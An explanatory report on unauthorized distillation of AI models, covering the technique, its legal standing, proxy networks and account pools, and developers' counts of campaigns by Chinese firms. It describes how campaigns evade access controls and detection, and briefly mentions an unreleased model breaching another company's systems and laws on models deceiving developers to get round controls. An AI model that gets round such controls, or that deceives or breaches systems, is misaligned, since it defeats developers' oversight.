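# How AI developers respond to suspected model extraction and coordinated abuse of their platforms

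## What distillation is and how it became a dispute

Distillation is a method of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distill their own models, often to turn a large model into a smaller one that costs less to run. Since early 2025, distillation has also been the subject of a dispute. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, say that Chinese rivals have trained their models on the outputs of American ones, often collected through networks of false accounts. Google has reported similar activity without naming anyone. In 2026 the US government took up the accusation.

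The developers look for coordinated campaigns in their traffic, try to trace them to particular companies, ban the accounts and change what their models return. They also share evidence with one another and with governments, and sometimes name a company in public. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised the matter in July 2026, according to a Reuters review in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

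### From a response to a training record

A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers that turn a piece of text into a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts those numbers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides training into two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how text continues, using an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer refines the model on good worked solutions and on problems with a score attached. A teacher's outputs can be used in either phase, though most of the accusations concern post-training.

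The procedure is not complicated. A developer gathers a set of prompts, sends them to the teacher, saves the responses, throws out the bad ones and trains the student on the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes records with three parts in the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026): the prompt, the answer, and the reasoning trace, which is the step-by-step text that a model produces before its answer. An invented record might look like this:

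| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A bus leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive? |
| Reasoning trace | 95 minutes is 1 hour and 35 minutes. One hour after 14:40 is 15:40. Another 35 minutes makes 16:15. |
| Answer | 16:15 |

During training the student receives the prompt and has to predict everything after it, one token at a time. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

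L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where x is the prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's trace and answer, and p is the probability that the student assigns to each token given everything before it. L is small when the student assigns high probability to the teacher's text. Each training step shifts the weights a little so that L falls.

Training on one record changes the student very little, but after many thousands it tends to break problems up the way the teacher does, including problems that appeared in no record. Reasoning traces are so valuable to a distiller because they show the teacher's steps. The answer 16:15 alone shows little about how to add times. Developers usually hide the full trace from customers, partly because it is so useful for distillation.

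The idea of distillation goes back at least to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, which Toner (2026), a policy researcher, cited in testimony to the US Senate. In that version, the student model learns from all the probabilities the teacher model assigns, so it also learns which wrong answers the teacher rated as nearly right. A company that distils its own model can still do this, or can train the student on the teacher's internal activations. Someone who queries a rival's model generally sees only the output text, so they get less information from each example.

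### Answers, tasks and grades

In the bus example, the teacher supplies answers. Engineers call this kind of training, in which the student imitates good solutions, supervised fine-tuning. The Reuters review includes a well-documented case. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with a second OpenAI model, and assembling 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these examples to further train a version of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. As NDTV reported, the researchers also cautioned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

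A teacher can also write the problems that the student trains on. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The developer therefore needs many tasks that are hard, varied and possible to check. If the teacher supplies only the tasks, the student has to work out the solutions itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes efforts by some distillers to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks. The company's later *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses Zhipu, a Chinese developer that trades abroad as Z.ai, of using Claude to write tasks, supply solutions and implement the tests.

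The last way to use a teacher model is as a grader. A few lines of code can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but judging whether someone has converted a whole codebase into another programming language with every feature intact takes a very capable model, as CNAS points out. A developer without one may use a rival's. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 reasoning model, had Claude grade responses against a rubric, making Claude the reward model (the component that produces the score) for reinforcement learning. If the teacher returns only a number, the student never trains on the teacher's text and need not sound like it. The developer can also train the student on the teacher's explanation of the grade, if it gives one.

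These uses overlap in practice. A developer may also have the teacher clean a dataset by removing duplicates and faulty reasoning, which CNAS counts as a separate method. Press reports do not always distinguish the uses either. In a Reuters report on OpenAI's February 2026 complaint, Seetharaman and Arámburo explained distillation only as an older model grading a newer one's answers, while most other accounts describe only imitation. Readers therefore cannot tell from the word "distilled" alone how a company used a model's outputs.

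### How distillation differs from stealing a model

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model at full capability without further training. But getting the weights requires breaking into the developer's systems or having help from inside, and CNAS notes that American companies have spent heavily on preventing both.

A distiller sends requests as a customer would and keeps the responses. It never accesses the weights, so spending on secure storage and insider checks does nothing to stop it. The responses give it a dataset, but it still needs a decent model of its own and the computing power to train it, and the result depends on how many outputs it collected. Even the accusers accept that the copy is partial. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in April 2026 that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original",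 in a passage that Asia Times printed.

In distillation, developers collect a model's outputs, so the common phrase "stolen models" is misleading as a description of what they obtain. Whether the law should treat those outputs as stolen property is a separate question.

### When an ordinary method becomes an accusation

Nobody in the dispute objects to distillation itself. Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller models that anyone can download, OpenAI sells tools that let business customers distil its models into custom versions, and the Allen Institute for AI used the technique for its open model Olmo 3. Anthropic describes distillation as widely used and legitimate.

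The objection depends on how the outsider got in, and four terms are needed to follow it:

- An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which a customer's software sends requests to a model and receives responses.
- An account ties those requests to a customer and a means of payment.
- Terms of use are the contract that the customer accepts, and those of OpenAI and Anthropic restrict training competing models on their outputs.
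- A regional restriction is a refusal to serve certain countries; Anthropic sells no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

Distillation is an ordinary method, but it draws accusations when the distiller has no permission, hides what it is doing, and does it on a large scale. Whatever OpenAI's terms allowed, the researchers in the Shanghai project used a few thousand answers and published an account of how they did it. Anthropic's case against Alibaba, by contrast, involves thousands of fraudulent accounts and more than 151 million exchanges (each a request and its response).

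The accusers weigh these features differently. Anthropic has the tightest definition. In September 2026 it defined "illicit distillation" as an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" in which someone extracts one model's abilities without permission and reproduces them in another. This definition requires all three features but treats fraud only as the typical means. Not every case Anthropic cites clearly fits. It included SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, partly because SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Buying transcripts requires no false account and may involve no requests to Claude, so calling it covert extraction stretches the phrase.

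In a memo to federal agencies, Kratsios accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns, which he called "surreptitious" and "unauthorized". His office also described distillation as a "vital part" of a competitive AI industry, but called it unacceptable when aimed at undermining American research and development, MeriTalk reported. That test depends on the distiller's purpose, which is much harder to establish than the use of a false account.

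In 2026, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation issued a joint advisory on the subject, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It distinguishes distillation as a "legitimate and useful technique" from "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" activity that extracts restricted, proprietary capabilities, but gives no definition. The agencies do not say how to test whether activity is "malicious", though they separately describe breaches of terms and evasion of detection, which could be checked. They also charge that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it. Counting requests cannot settle that claim, because it concerns what the companies gained.

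None of the three gives a threshold for "industrial-scale". In February 2026 Anthropic used the phrase for both DeepSeek, with about 150,000 exchanges, and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, with about 13 million, almost ninety times as many. CNAS defines "adversarial distillation" as the work of a foreign adversary, so the term would not cover an American company doing the same thing to an American rival. The Frontier Model Forum uses the same term regardless of nationality.

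The disputed cases all involve a lack of permission, so "unauthorized distillation" is the neutral name for distillation against the wishes or terms of the teacher model's developer. Security specialists also use the term "model extraction" for copying a model's abilities by querying it.

### Chronology

- Late January 2025: OpenAI tells the *Financial Times* that it has seen some evidence of distillation and suspects DeepSeek, a report summarised in OODA Loop's *OpenAI says it has evidence China’s DeepSeek used its model*.
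- 12 February 2026: OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, as Taipei Times (2026) reported.
- 12 February 2026: Google's Threat Intelligence Group publishes its own report on distillation, which Mahmood (2026) cited in testimony to the same committee.
- 23 February 2026: Anthropic publicly accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.
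- 23 April 2026: Kratsios sends the White House memo, the subject of Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*; it names no company, as Defense One (2026) noted.
- June 2026: Anthropic sets out its complaint about Alibaba in a letter.
- September 2026: Anthropic report further campaigns by seven Chinese developers, Alibaba among them.
- 8 September 2026: The three US agencies issue the joint advisory, which carries the number AA26-251A according to WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026), and name six Chinese companies.
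- 17 November 2026: Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents appears in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) and elsewhere.

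## Which rules unauthorized distillation breaks

No US statute forbids distillation by name. The Reuters review, published in The Standard (2026), describes the practice as not illegal, and Guan's *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* calls it "largely uncharted by U.S. law". A developer that objects therefore has to point to something else the distiller did, such as breaking a contract, lying about its identity or getting around a block.

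A company whose customer breaks a contract can close the account and sue for its losses. Prosecutors can act only if the conduct is a crime, and calling unauthorized distillation "theft" blurs that difference. The table gives a rough judgement of each legal ground under US law, which is the subject of most published analysis.

| Ground of complaint | Kind of wrong | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Terms against training competing models | Breach of contract | Doubtful, and untested in court |
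| Bans on use from certain countries | Breach of contract | Good grounds for closing an account, poor ones for damages |
| False identities | Breach of contract, possibly fraud | Depends on what the lie obtained |
| Stolen cards and keys | Crime | Strong against whoever knowingly used them |
| Copyright in outputs | Civil wrong, sometimes a crime | Very weak |
| Trade secrets | Civil wrong or crime | Weak for ordinary outputs |
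| Computer misuse | Crime, with civil claims too | Weak for breaking terms, better for getting round a block |

### Terms of use and regional bans

OpenAI's restriction on training competing models has some exceptions, and Anthropic can give permission for such training. Proving that a contract exists is the easiest part of enforcing these terms. Henderson and Lemley (2025) explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that US courts generally enforce terms that a user had to click to accept, and refuse to enforce terms merely posted on a website. ChatGPT has used a notice beside a sign-in button, which falls between the two. Anthropic makes people accept its terms when they create an account, so a company that opened thousands of accounts would struggle to deny having agreed.

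Whether a court would enforce this term is much less certain, because of a doctrine called preemption. Federal copyright law overrides state law, including contract law, where a state claim would amount to a copyright claim. AI developers probably own no copyright in what their models write, but a term that controls how people copy and reuse that text gives developers much the same control as copyright would.

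Courts disagree about how far preemption goes. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a song-lyrics site, that Google had breached the site's terms by copying lyrics. Genius did not own the lyrics, and Henderson and Lemley consider the case almost identical to distillation. In 2024 Judge William Alsup, in California, dismissed claims by the social network X against a company that had scraped public posts. Other courts follow a 1996 decision, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, which upheld a contract barring commercial use of a database. A developer's chances would depend partly on where it sued, but Henderson and Lemley think bans on competing models are the AI terms most likely to be preempted.

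Even a valid contract binds only the parties who made it. If a customer passes responses to another company that trains on them, that company has promised the developer nothing. This makes it hard to treat SenseTime's purchase of Claude transcripts as a breach. The sellers may have broken Anthropic's terms, but SenseTime could have bought the transcripts without accepting those terms. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* adds that a breach is hard to prove when requests arrive through intermediaries in several countries, because the developer has to show who acted, through which account, with what intent and with what measurable harm. Harm is hard to measure if the account holders paid their bills, since the developer would have to estimate the sales it lost to a rival that might have improved anyway.

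Nobody has tested these arguments in court. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no model developer had sought damages or an injunction under such terms. A year later, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had announced no lawsuit against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or MiniMax. Developers have a reason not to sue. They scraped much of their own training data from the web, perhaps sometimes against websites' terms, and a ruling that enforced terms of use would help those websites sue them.

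Regional bans have a stronger legal basis, because a company can generally choose whom to serve. Henderson and Lemley accept that OpenAI could refuse anyone access to ChatGPT, though they doubt some of the conditions it attaches to that access. Anthropic can close an account run from China without settling who owns Claude's answers.

Such a ban is still a company's sales policy, so evading it does not by itself break a public law. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the campaigns undermined US export controls, which is a weaker charge than saying the distillers violated them.

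### Copyright, patents and trade secrets

Copyright is the weakest basis for a claim against unauthorized distillation. US law protects works by human authors, and in January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that writing a prompt does not generally make a person the author of the response. According to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, the Office also rejected arguments that Congress should change the law to counter foreign companies distilling American models. Several developers disclaim ownership of outputs or assign any rights to the user, which leaves them little copyright to enforce.

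A developer also cannot claim copyright because of what it spent building the teacher model. The Supreme Court held in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that hard work alone does not create a copyright. Copyright does not cover methods either, so it does not protect the way Claude breaks up a problem, which a student model can learn without reproducing protected text.

Patents cover methods, but a company that patents a training technique has to publish it, and AI developers guard their techniques closely. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that the leading developers have not claimed patent infringement.

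Developers have a better argument under trade-secret law. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep hidden. Weights and unpublished training methods qualify easily. Ordinary responses are harder to call secret, since the developer sends them to anyone with an account. American trade-secret law also permits reverse engineering, studying a lawfully acquired product to learn how it works.

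A lawyer for the developer would argue that the trade secret is everything the model has learned, taken as a whole. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out this theory, in which the owner spent billions of dollars on that body of knowledge and chose to offer it only through controlled access. Millions of responses might reveal a good deal of it, even though a single response reveals almost nothing.

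*Compulife v. Newman* offers some precedent. A federal appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass scraping of life-insurance quotes to proceed, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Sokhansanj doubts that the case extends to distillation, because it concerned a proprietary database and alleged copying of code. The comparison is also weaker because the scraped quotes came from an existing database, whereas a model composes its responses on request, and the student trained on them only approximates the teacher.

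Sokhansanj concedes that the claim would be stronger if distillers had obtained hidden material such as full reasoning traces, but in July 2026 he saw no evidence that they had. By then, Anthropic had described requests for Claude to set out the reasoning behind finished answers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Explanations written afterwards are valuable training data, but they need not match the hidden traces, so these requests do not show that anyone obtained a secret.

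### Fraud and computer misuse

The simplest criminal case involves stolen cards or stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. Paying with a stolen card is a crime whatever the buyer does with the purchase, so a prosecutor need not argue about distillation. Proving who knew about the theft is harder, because an AI company that buys access from a proxy service, a reseller with its own stock of accounts, may not know how the reseller paid for them.

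Giving an invented name breaches the terms and justifies closing the account, but it is less clearly fraud. To prove federal wire fraud, prosecutors would also have to identify the money or property that the customer lied to get. If the customer paid full price, prosecutors would again have to argue that access to a model, or the text it returns, counts as property.

Computer-misuse law avoids that problem because it concerns access. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, makes it a crime to enter a computer system without authorization or to exceed the access one has. Many courts once read it to cover anyone who broke a website's terms. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a person exceeds their access by entering a part of the system that is off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. Henderson and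 Lemley conclude that a developer can no longer sue under the act over broken terms alone.

Developers often cut off users whom they suspect of distillation. Sokhansanj argues that someone who then returns through false accounts or misrepresented credentials could face civil or criminal liability. In one supporting case, *United States v. Cuomo*, a federal appeals court affirmed convictions of people who had entered other people's details on a public state website to extract protected records. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, is more confident, and considers violations "likely present" where a campaign uses thousands of fraudulent accounts to defeat access controls.

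That confidence seems justified only for some campaigns. Using a stolen key closely resembles *Cuomo*, since the user gets past an access control with somebody else's credentials. A first-time customer who signs up under an invented name has not taken anyone's credentials or evaded an earlier ban. A banned user who returns falls somewhere in between, and the developer's case would depend heavily on its records of whom it had banned and when.

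Even a strong legal claim may not produce a remedy. Sarah Tishler, a commercial litigator whose comments appear in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, pointed out that much of the conduct happens outside the United States, where American courts can do little about it. The Center for Data Innovation likewise considers criminal cases against people in China often unenforceable.

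Some members of Congress would rather use sanctions, which need no trial. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* described Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and consider them for trade blacklisting and other sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in April 2026. A draft report by the House committee on China went further, urging officials to treat extraction as industrial espionage and refer cases for possible prosecution.

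Neither proposal settles what the offence would be. As late as October 2026, two representatives proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define "AI distillation attacks", according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Sokhansanj warns against defining distillation itself as trade-secret theft. The idea could eventually spread to private lawsuits and wider legislation, and poorly targeted rules could keep legitimate open models from competing.

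Chinese developers are also uncertain about the rules. Reuters reported that some had asked their own industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs for training.

### The double-standard objection

Many people objected to these accusations coming from companies that had themselves been accused of copyright infringement. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. Lichtenberg reported that this came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Computer Weekly listed further claims, including a $3 billion suit against Anthropic by music publishers and 12 copyright cases against OpenAI in New York.

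Anthropic has defended training on copyrighted work as fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without consent. It told the Copyright Office in 2023 that training analyses statistical relationships between words and serves no expressive purpose. In a separate case it argued that it could not license enough text to train a large model at any price. Google has described distillation of its Gemini models as a form of intellectual-property theft. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their own use of other people's work differed from the Chinese companies' conduct, and received no response before publication.

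Henderson and Lemley argue that training a new model on an older one's outputs looks like the kind of transformative use that AI companies say makes their own training lawful. If courts enforced the terms forbidding it anyway, they would create an "uncomfortable asymmetry" in which developers could use the world's data freely while controlling what others learned from theirs. The asymmetry is greater than it first appears because model outputs, unlike books, generally have no copyright owner.

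The second part of the objection is that AI companies distil one another. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally do this to each other. American companies have also distilled Chinese models. In 2025, Nvidia trained its Llama-Nemotron models partly on reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1. That example gives the critics little support, because DeepSeek had released R1 on terms that expressly allowed distillation.

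The accusers can reply that the wrong lies in the concealment and fraud. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate in general and bases its complaint on fraudulent accounts, broken terms and evaded regional restrictions. This is a good answer to "everyone does it", because a company that runs thousands of false accounts has deceived its supplier, and the supplier's own record on copyright does not excuse that.

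But the reply is an objection only to how the distiller gained access. Judge Alsup made a similar distinction in the authors' case against Anthropic in 2025, when he held that training on the books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not. By the same reasoning, a distiller could be liable for using false accounts and still be free to train on what it collected. The comparison is also uncomfortable for Anthropic because the authors' surviving claim was about how Anthropic had obtained its own data.

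The reply also does not justify the terms of use, which would bar even a competitor that signed up under its own name and paid in full. Nor does it cover a buyer of second-hand transcripts who deceived nobody. If the wrong is fraud, "account fraud" would be a more accurate name than "distillation attack". In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert worries that careless talk will lead people to associate a common research technique with corporate manipulation and crime.

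### What the safety frameworks cover

The leading American developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they look for in their models and the precautions they plan to take. These frameworks deal far more with stolen weights than with copied outputs.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force from July 2026, deals with catastrophic risks. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the developer be able to make a strong argument that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights makes catastrophe significantly more likely. For more capable models, it recommends security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

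These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. It plans to keep protections at least as strong as those it calls ASL-3. Its non-binding plans for ASL-3 from October 2024, which remain on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), included requiring several people to authorize access to weights, granting that access only temporarily, and planting fake weights to expose intruders. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand.

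Distillation appears only in the policy's changelog. An earlier version committed Anthropic to protecting models at its ASL-2 security level against "distillation attacks". Anthropic removed the commitment in October 2024, reasoning that models at that level had not reached potentially harmful thresholds, but added that distillation remained a concern for more capable models. A full rewrite of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026, one day after Anthropic publicly accused the three Chinese companies, but it did not restore the commitment.

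This omission is strange because Anthropic has publicly argued that distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards and could spread abilities useful for making bioweapons. If so, a successful distillation campaign could create the kind of risk the policy is meant to manage. The passages on product use might cover distillation if read broadly, but the measures they list are aimed at users who ask Claude for dangerous help. A distiller can ask Claude to solve ordinary coding problems without triggering them.

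OpenAI divides the subject between two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could create new risks of severe harm, such as help with biological weapons, and calls for security controls on models that reach its thresholds. A rival's gain in coding skill is not obviously a severe harm of that kind. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after one unreleased model had breached another AI company's systems and a second may have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

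OpenAI (2026) published the other document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU code of practice. The framework has a chapter on security risk management and a procedure for investigating "critical safety incidents" and reporting them externally.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also links dangerous model abilities to levels of security against weight theft. Google complained about distillation separately, in a February 2026 report by its Threat Intelligence Group that described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at reproducing Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

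In practice, developers handle extraction through their terms of use, their usage policies and the teams that investigate misuse. The terms and policies place duties on the customer and give the developer the right to close an account, but they do not require the developer to look for campaigns or to tell anyone what it finds.

### Whether a developer must report a campaign

Reporting duties could supply that obligation, but existing ones focus on physical harm and catastrophe. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The definition covers four kinds of event:

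- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The developer would not have to report a distillation campaign, because distillers don't access the model's weights and the campaign by itself injures nobody. Even stealing the weights would not trigger the reporting duty until someone was harmed.

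The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators first passed in June 2025 came closer to covering extraction campaigns, because it listed unauthorized use of a frontier model among reportable incidents. But the incident also had to give demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer would have had to believe that the distilled model made such harm more likely. Lawmakers later agreed to amendments that brought the act nearer to California's.

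In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the code of practice explains how they can comply. The act defines a serious incident by its results:

- death or serious harm to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

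The code also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the removal of model weights. Collecting responses through customer accounts does not naturally fit any of these categories. A developer could argue that it is harm to property, but would then have to show that it had property rights in the outputs.

Developers that have told governments about extraction campaigns therefore appear to have done so by choice. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could change the rules on incidents generally. Introduced in July 2026, it would require companies training the most capable models to report safety incidents, and would bring the California, New York and Illinois frontier-safety laws under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In mid-September it was still waiting for a committee hearing.

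## How campaigns collect model outputs and what they gain

Anthropic does not sell Claude to companies in China, so a Chinese developer that wants Claude's outputs needs access through someone else. Collecting millions of outputs requires many accounts, which a grey market supplies. Most of the market's customers only want to use the models, but a developer can run a distillation campaign through the same services, and some of the services sell records of what their customers typed.

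### Proxy services and account pools

A proxy service forwards each customer's request to the model through an account the proxy controls, then returns the response. The model's developer sees the proxy's account but can't directly see the customer. Chinese users call these services "transfer stations". The US House Foreign Affairs Committee reported that they are built largely on open-source relay software, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

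A large proxy service spreads requests across an account pool, a set of accounts it manages together. In February 2026 Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned one account, the operator replaced it with another.

Campaigns also go through other sellers of the same models. Cloud companies offer Claude to their own customers, and aggregators sell access to many developers' models through a single API. In the joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI warn that aggregators automatically obscure details about who sent a request. The agencies also describe operators who spread requests over several routes and switch automatically when a developer blocks one. Each seller then sees only part of the campaign.

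Campaigns can also collect outputs through subscriptions. API customers usually pay by the token, whereas premium subscribers pay a fixed fee, so each response costs less as they request more. The agencies accuse Chinese companies of buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

Some grey-market access costs 70 to 90 percent less than the official price, according to Uren (2026) in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. *The Washington Post* found subscriptions that officially cost $100 on sale for $12, according to RTVI's Russian-language summary of the investigation, *Китай тайно использует американский ИИ для обучения своих нейросетей*.

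Sellers can charge so little partly because they split one subscription among several users and collect the free credits that come with new accounts. Others rely on stolen access. Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes thieves who take a customer's API key and use it or resell the access. The victim may notice only when a large bill arrives. Some sellers cheat their buyers by charging for a leading model and sending the requests to a cheaper one.

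Uren lists students, professors, software developers and hobbyists among the proxies' customers. An AI developer that finds a proxy account therefore hasn't necessarily found a distiller. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, makes the same point in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The market's size also makes distillation hard to stop at the source, because the proxies would still have plenty of paying customers even if every AI company stopped buying from them.

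### Conversations bought second-hand

A proxy operator can read every request and response that passes through its service, and many operators keep copies. Uren reports that some operators sell these logs to Chinese model makers, which helps the operators keep their prices low. The buyer gets real questions from programmers and other users, along with the American model's responses, without sending any requests itself.

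The transcripts SenseTime bought came from users of third-party applications and routing services, according to Anthropic. Anthropic also accused MiniMax of running its own proxy service through a shell company that had no visible connection to MiniMax. The service sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had set up the service to collect training data.

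That suspicion is reasonable, but a proxy set up purely to make money might offer the same models, because Chinese customers cannot easily buy American models elsewhere. Records showing that saved conversations entered MiniMax's training data would confirm the suspicion, but Anthropic did not publish any.

Second-hand transcripts are also less reliable than responses collected directly. A proxy may have secretly sent some requests to a cheaper model and labeled the answers as Claude's, so a buyer could train on answers from a weaker model than the one it paid for.

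On 8 June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some transfer stations lacked operating qualifications and protected data poorly, and that users' data was sometimes leaked or resold. Sinocism's *AI Transfer Stations* gives the warning in English.

### Users whose requests went to a rival

In September 2026 Anthropic alleged that Chinese developers had been sending Anthropic their own customers' conversations. People who chose Moonshot's Kimi model sometimes received answers that Claude had written. During one ten-day period Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic, most of them to Opus, one of the more capable Claude models. It used a proxy network of 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted training data from them.

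DeepSeek was allegedly more selective. It looked for requests from coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, marked those users, and passed some of their requests to Opus. These tools let a model work through a programming job over many steps, reading files and running commands. Records of this work are valuable to a developer that wants its own model to do the same.

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, served its customers answers from its own MiMo models, but saved the sessions and later replayed them through Claude to produce training data. Most of the replaying started just as a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have offered the trial to collect sessions from developers abroad. The timing is consistent with this, but companies offer free trials for many reasons, and Xiaomi might have decided to replay the sessions only after it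 had a large number of them.

In all these cases, the customer supplied a realistic task for free. Moonshot and DeepSeek could also use Claude's answer to serve the customer and then to train a model.

The customers bore the privacy cost. Anthropic gives several examples:

- A user whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military gave Kimi surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a tracked person was behaving abnormally.
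- An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company exposed internal code and working credentials belonging to several major firms.
- An IT operator using DeepSeek exposed credentials for a Russian government database while handling data from an agency linked to the defence ministry.
- Engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau used DeepSeek for a tool that compared people's movements with police records.
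- Hundreds of Xiaomi's users had names, contact details or company data in the sessions that Xiaomi replayed, which were in at least a dozen languages.

These people had agreed to share their data with one company, but it also went to Anthropic through proxy services, which often keep and sell copies. Anthropic's investigators evidently examined some of the data, since they described it publicly. The Chinese police engineers would presumably mind that most, but a business with ordinary trade secrets may have more to fear from the proxy services.

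Anthropic says these practices are probably inconsistent with privacy laws and the companies' own terms, but does not specify which laws. It says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers. It found no indication that Xiaomi had exposed Americans' data, although many of the sessions came through routing services popular in the United States and Europe.

### What Anthropic has counted

Anthropic has published figures on three occasions, if its letter to US senators, which reached the press in June 2026, counts as publication.

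| Disclosure | Company | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | No separate figure |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | No separate figure |
| June 2026 letter | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
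| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
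| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |
| September 2026 | SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| September 2026 | MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The three companies in the February disclosure used about 24,000 accounts between them. The June figures come from the 10 June letter, as reported by Reuters in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

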